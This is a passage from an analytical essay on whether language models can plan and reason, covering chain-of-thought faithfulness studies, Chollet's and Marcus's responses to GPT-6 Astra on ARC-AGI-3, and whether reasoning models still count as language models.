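In 2025, his group trained models on path-finding problems, along with the steps a conventional search program took to solve them. The group then trained other models on those problems with wrong or irrelevant steps, such as the steps for a different problem. Quanta Magazine reports that this did not reduce accuracy. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and then gave a correct answer.

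Two other studies suggest the same. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought. In 2025, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined leading reasoning models with freely available weights. Between 30% and 60% of the steps in the models' chains of thought had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions, and deleting half the steps barely lowered their scores.

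These experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer. They also show that sensible-looking steps are not always the reason for a correct answer, but they do not show that the models rely only on memorization.

The models in the path-finding experiment were trained on steps unrelated to the problems, so they never learned to use meaningful ones. Their success shows that this task can be learned without meaningful steps. A model that has learned to rely on its written steps might still fail if someone scrambled them. A model that wrote steps that were invalid for the search program may have been using a different method internally.

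The dots have a theoretical limit. Extra dots let the model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series in which each depends on the last, because the model cannot write an intermediate result into a dot and continue from there. In the puzzle of the swapped cups, a model that wrote only dots would have to work through the whole list of swaps within its fixed number of layers. Many planning problems need a long series of dependent calculations.

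Steps that rarely affect the answer can be useful. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10 problems out of 100 and then corrects all 10 by checking its work. Deleting the check on the other 90 would change nothing, so most checks would appear to have no effect, but deleting all of them would lower the model's accuracy from 100% to 90%. The Northeastern and Berkeley figures also imply that between 40% and 70% of steps had more than a minimal effect.

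Other results suggest that writing out a chain of thought matters a lot on some tasks. GPT-5 with a chain of thought could add hundreds of times as many numbers in one turn as DeepSeek-V3 could without one. But this comparison uses two different models and doesn't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its length. A better experiment would replace a strong reasoning model's chain of thought on a large stacking puzzle with a string of dots of equal length, then check whether the model still found a valid plan. If it did, Kambhampati's account would gain a lot of support.

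Outsiders cannot do this with OpenAI's best models. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the *Sparks* study of GPT-4 and now works at OpenAI, told Quanta that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He said that Apple's negative results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI published for the unit distance proof, but that text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of OpenAI's Codex model. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

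Part of the disagreement is about words. In 1976, Drew McDermott, who later brought disguised puzzles to the planning competition, mocked programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Kambhampati's group makes a similar, reasonable complaint about "thinking" and "reasoning traces". The same test applies to "retrieval", a name that does not explain how a model arrives at a new proof.

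The experiments on traces do not support the claim that language models cannot plan. A validator checks only the plan, not the chain of thought, so a valid plan counts however the model found it. The experiments matter more where no such check exists. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system, and a chain of thought that only looks convincing gives them little basis for that trust.

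### Chollet: the largest revision

Chollet responded to o3 on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced it. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, he called its scores a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models", and added, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

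Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% on his test within a year. The preview of o3 passed that mark, but only with training on the public puzzles and a great many attempts at each hidden one, so whether he was wrong depends on what counts as a language model succeeding. OpenAI had not published o3's design, but in ARC Prize's report on the result, Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising. That would have made o3 a version of what he had recommended, a neural network guiding a search. DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month later, reasoned at length without any such search.

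His next forecast was also too cautious. In February 2026, just before the release of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet expected models to master its games in "about one year", and said scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the test. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September. Chollet then wrote that this had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the speed of progress would surprise many people. A Hacker News discussion started by intenex preserves both statements, and Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports the second.

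Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on The Decoder, says that Chollet also brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he had already done once in 2025. The article gives no new date, and the words "2x faster" referred to progress on his test, not to how soon he expects AGI.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected that a model might finish the games but would need many more moves than a person. Instead, Astra needed about half as many moves as a person. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

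In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated a much harsher remark by Chollet, that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said this in his June 2024 interview with Patel, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, so it is not evidence of what he thinks of Astra.

Chollet has kept his standard for general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. After Astra's release, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. In his earlier report on o3, Chollet offered a practical criterion, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

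Models could in principle meet that criterion, but a single new type of puzzle is enough to delay a conclusion. The first scores on each new test are more informative, because developers have not yet had a chance to prepare for it. The best initial score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, which fitted Chollet's view that models lack suitable programs for new kinds of task. If a model did well on ARC-AGI-4 on the day the test was released, and its developer had known nothing about the format, that would be strong evidence against his view. A low score followed by another rapid rise would be harder to interpret, because the rise could come from targeted training or from better general abilities.

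### Marcus: a victory for symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, welcomed Astra as support for his position. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly (for example, "the blue key opens door 3") so that a system can reason about them. On the day of Astra's release, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build and use such models.

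Astra's shorthand for the games supports Marcus on the value of explicit symbols. But in the main test the model had no program for handling symbols. It invented the notation and wrote it as ordinary text, one token at a time. If a trained network can produce symbols when needed, so that engineers do not have to build them in, then the critics of neural networks were right that planning requires symbols but wrong that such a network could not supply them. Marcus's preferred hybrid looks more like the separate experiment in which Astra wrote and ran programs.

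Marcus called his comments very tentative, partly because OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works. He said the key question was how robust its world models are, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on AI's ability to do ten difficult tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them. Researchers could test his view about symbols by preventing Astra from writing its shorthand. If it played just as well, the visible symbols could not have been the reason for its success.

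### Are reasoning models still language models?

The argument for the critics is that developers succeeded by adding what the critics had said was missing. LeCun wanted systems that search through possible actions, Kambhampati wanted verifiers, and Chollet wanted systems that adapt to the problem in front of them. Years of making models larger did little to improve scores on disguised planning puzzles or ARC. The big gains came with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long chains of thought and better harnesses. On this view, Astra does not refute a 2023 claim about language models, because it relies on additions that those models lacked.

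Kambhampati and colleagues give this argument some support. They write that a system that explores several possibilities in parallel before answering is fundamentally different from one that simply starts writing. They do not say the same of models like R1, which differ from ordinary language models only in their training. In R1, they write, "every token is generated just like it would be in a standard LLM". They also reject the idea that R1 adapts its computation to a problem in a new way, because earlier models already wrote longer answers to some questions than to others.

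Reinforcement learning alone doesn't separate reasoning models from earlier language models either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also trained with it, using a reward for answers people prefer. Kambhampati and colleagues count models trained this way as large language models, and the critics did not exempt ChatGPT or GPT-4 in 2023. The main change since then is the reward, which now often depends on whether the answer is correct.

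There is also evidence that ordinary next-token training can pass on skills learned through reinforcement learning. Developers can train a second model to predict, token by token, verified solutions written by a reasoning model. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the second model can match the first and sometimes overtake it. So a model can acquire these skills while writing one token at a time and learning by prediction, and the text it learns from matters more than either. But a verifier had to pick out the successful attempts to produce that text, which is close to what Kambhampati had been recommending.

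To judge the defence, it helps to sort the successes by how much help the model had while it was working:

| Result | Outside help during the task | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1 | Software ran thousands of its programs and selected among them | The model with a search designed by a person |
| Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Alpöge guided the approach, and Lean checked the proof | The model with an expert and a verifier |
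| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, best score | The harness kept and summarised the model's earlier reasoning | Mostly the model |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on new planning tasks | None: one attempt and no tools | The model |

The critics can fairly set aside the first two rows when the question is what a language model can do alone, but they can't set aside the last. Google's service may have run some hidden search before returning Gemini's answers, but R1's weights are public and anyone can inspect how it runs. R1 solved about a quarter of the planning tasks with random names, where GPT-4.1 had solved none. That is a modest share, but it is enough to contradict the claim that no such system can plan. Because R1 had extra training, its result doesn't show whether a larger model without that training could have done the same.

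OpenAI may also have changed how its model computes each token. Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times before producing each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats these reports as rumours. He explains that looping adds hidden computation, just as the extra layers of a larger model would. A looped model would still be autoregressive, because it would still produce one token at a time from the text so far. If the number of loops were fixed, its computation per token would still have a fixed limit, though a higher one. A model that determined its own number of loops would not have the fixed limit that LeCun and Kambhampati described.

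Whatever the cause, Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Latent Space quotes measurements by the UK government's AI Security Institute that put Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still far shorter than the working week METR estimated for Astra as an agent. But it suggests that a growing share of the work happens where nobody can read it, which will make Kambhampati's question about the role of the written steps harder to answer.

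A model trained only to predict ordinary text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, could still disprove the claim that scale alone is not enough if it solved new planning puzzles with randomized names. But this experiment becomes harder to interpret every year. The internet already contained some worked solutions in 2023, and developers have since published large collections of reasoning written by R1 and filtered by software. A model trained on today's internet may learn from solutions that a verifier selected, even if its own developer never uses a verifier.
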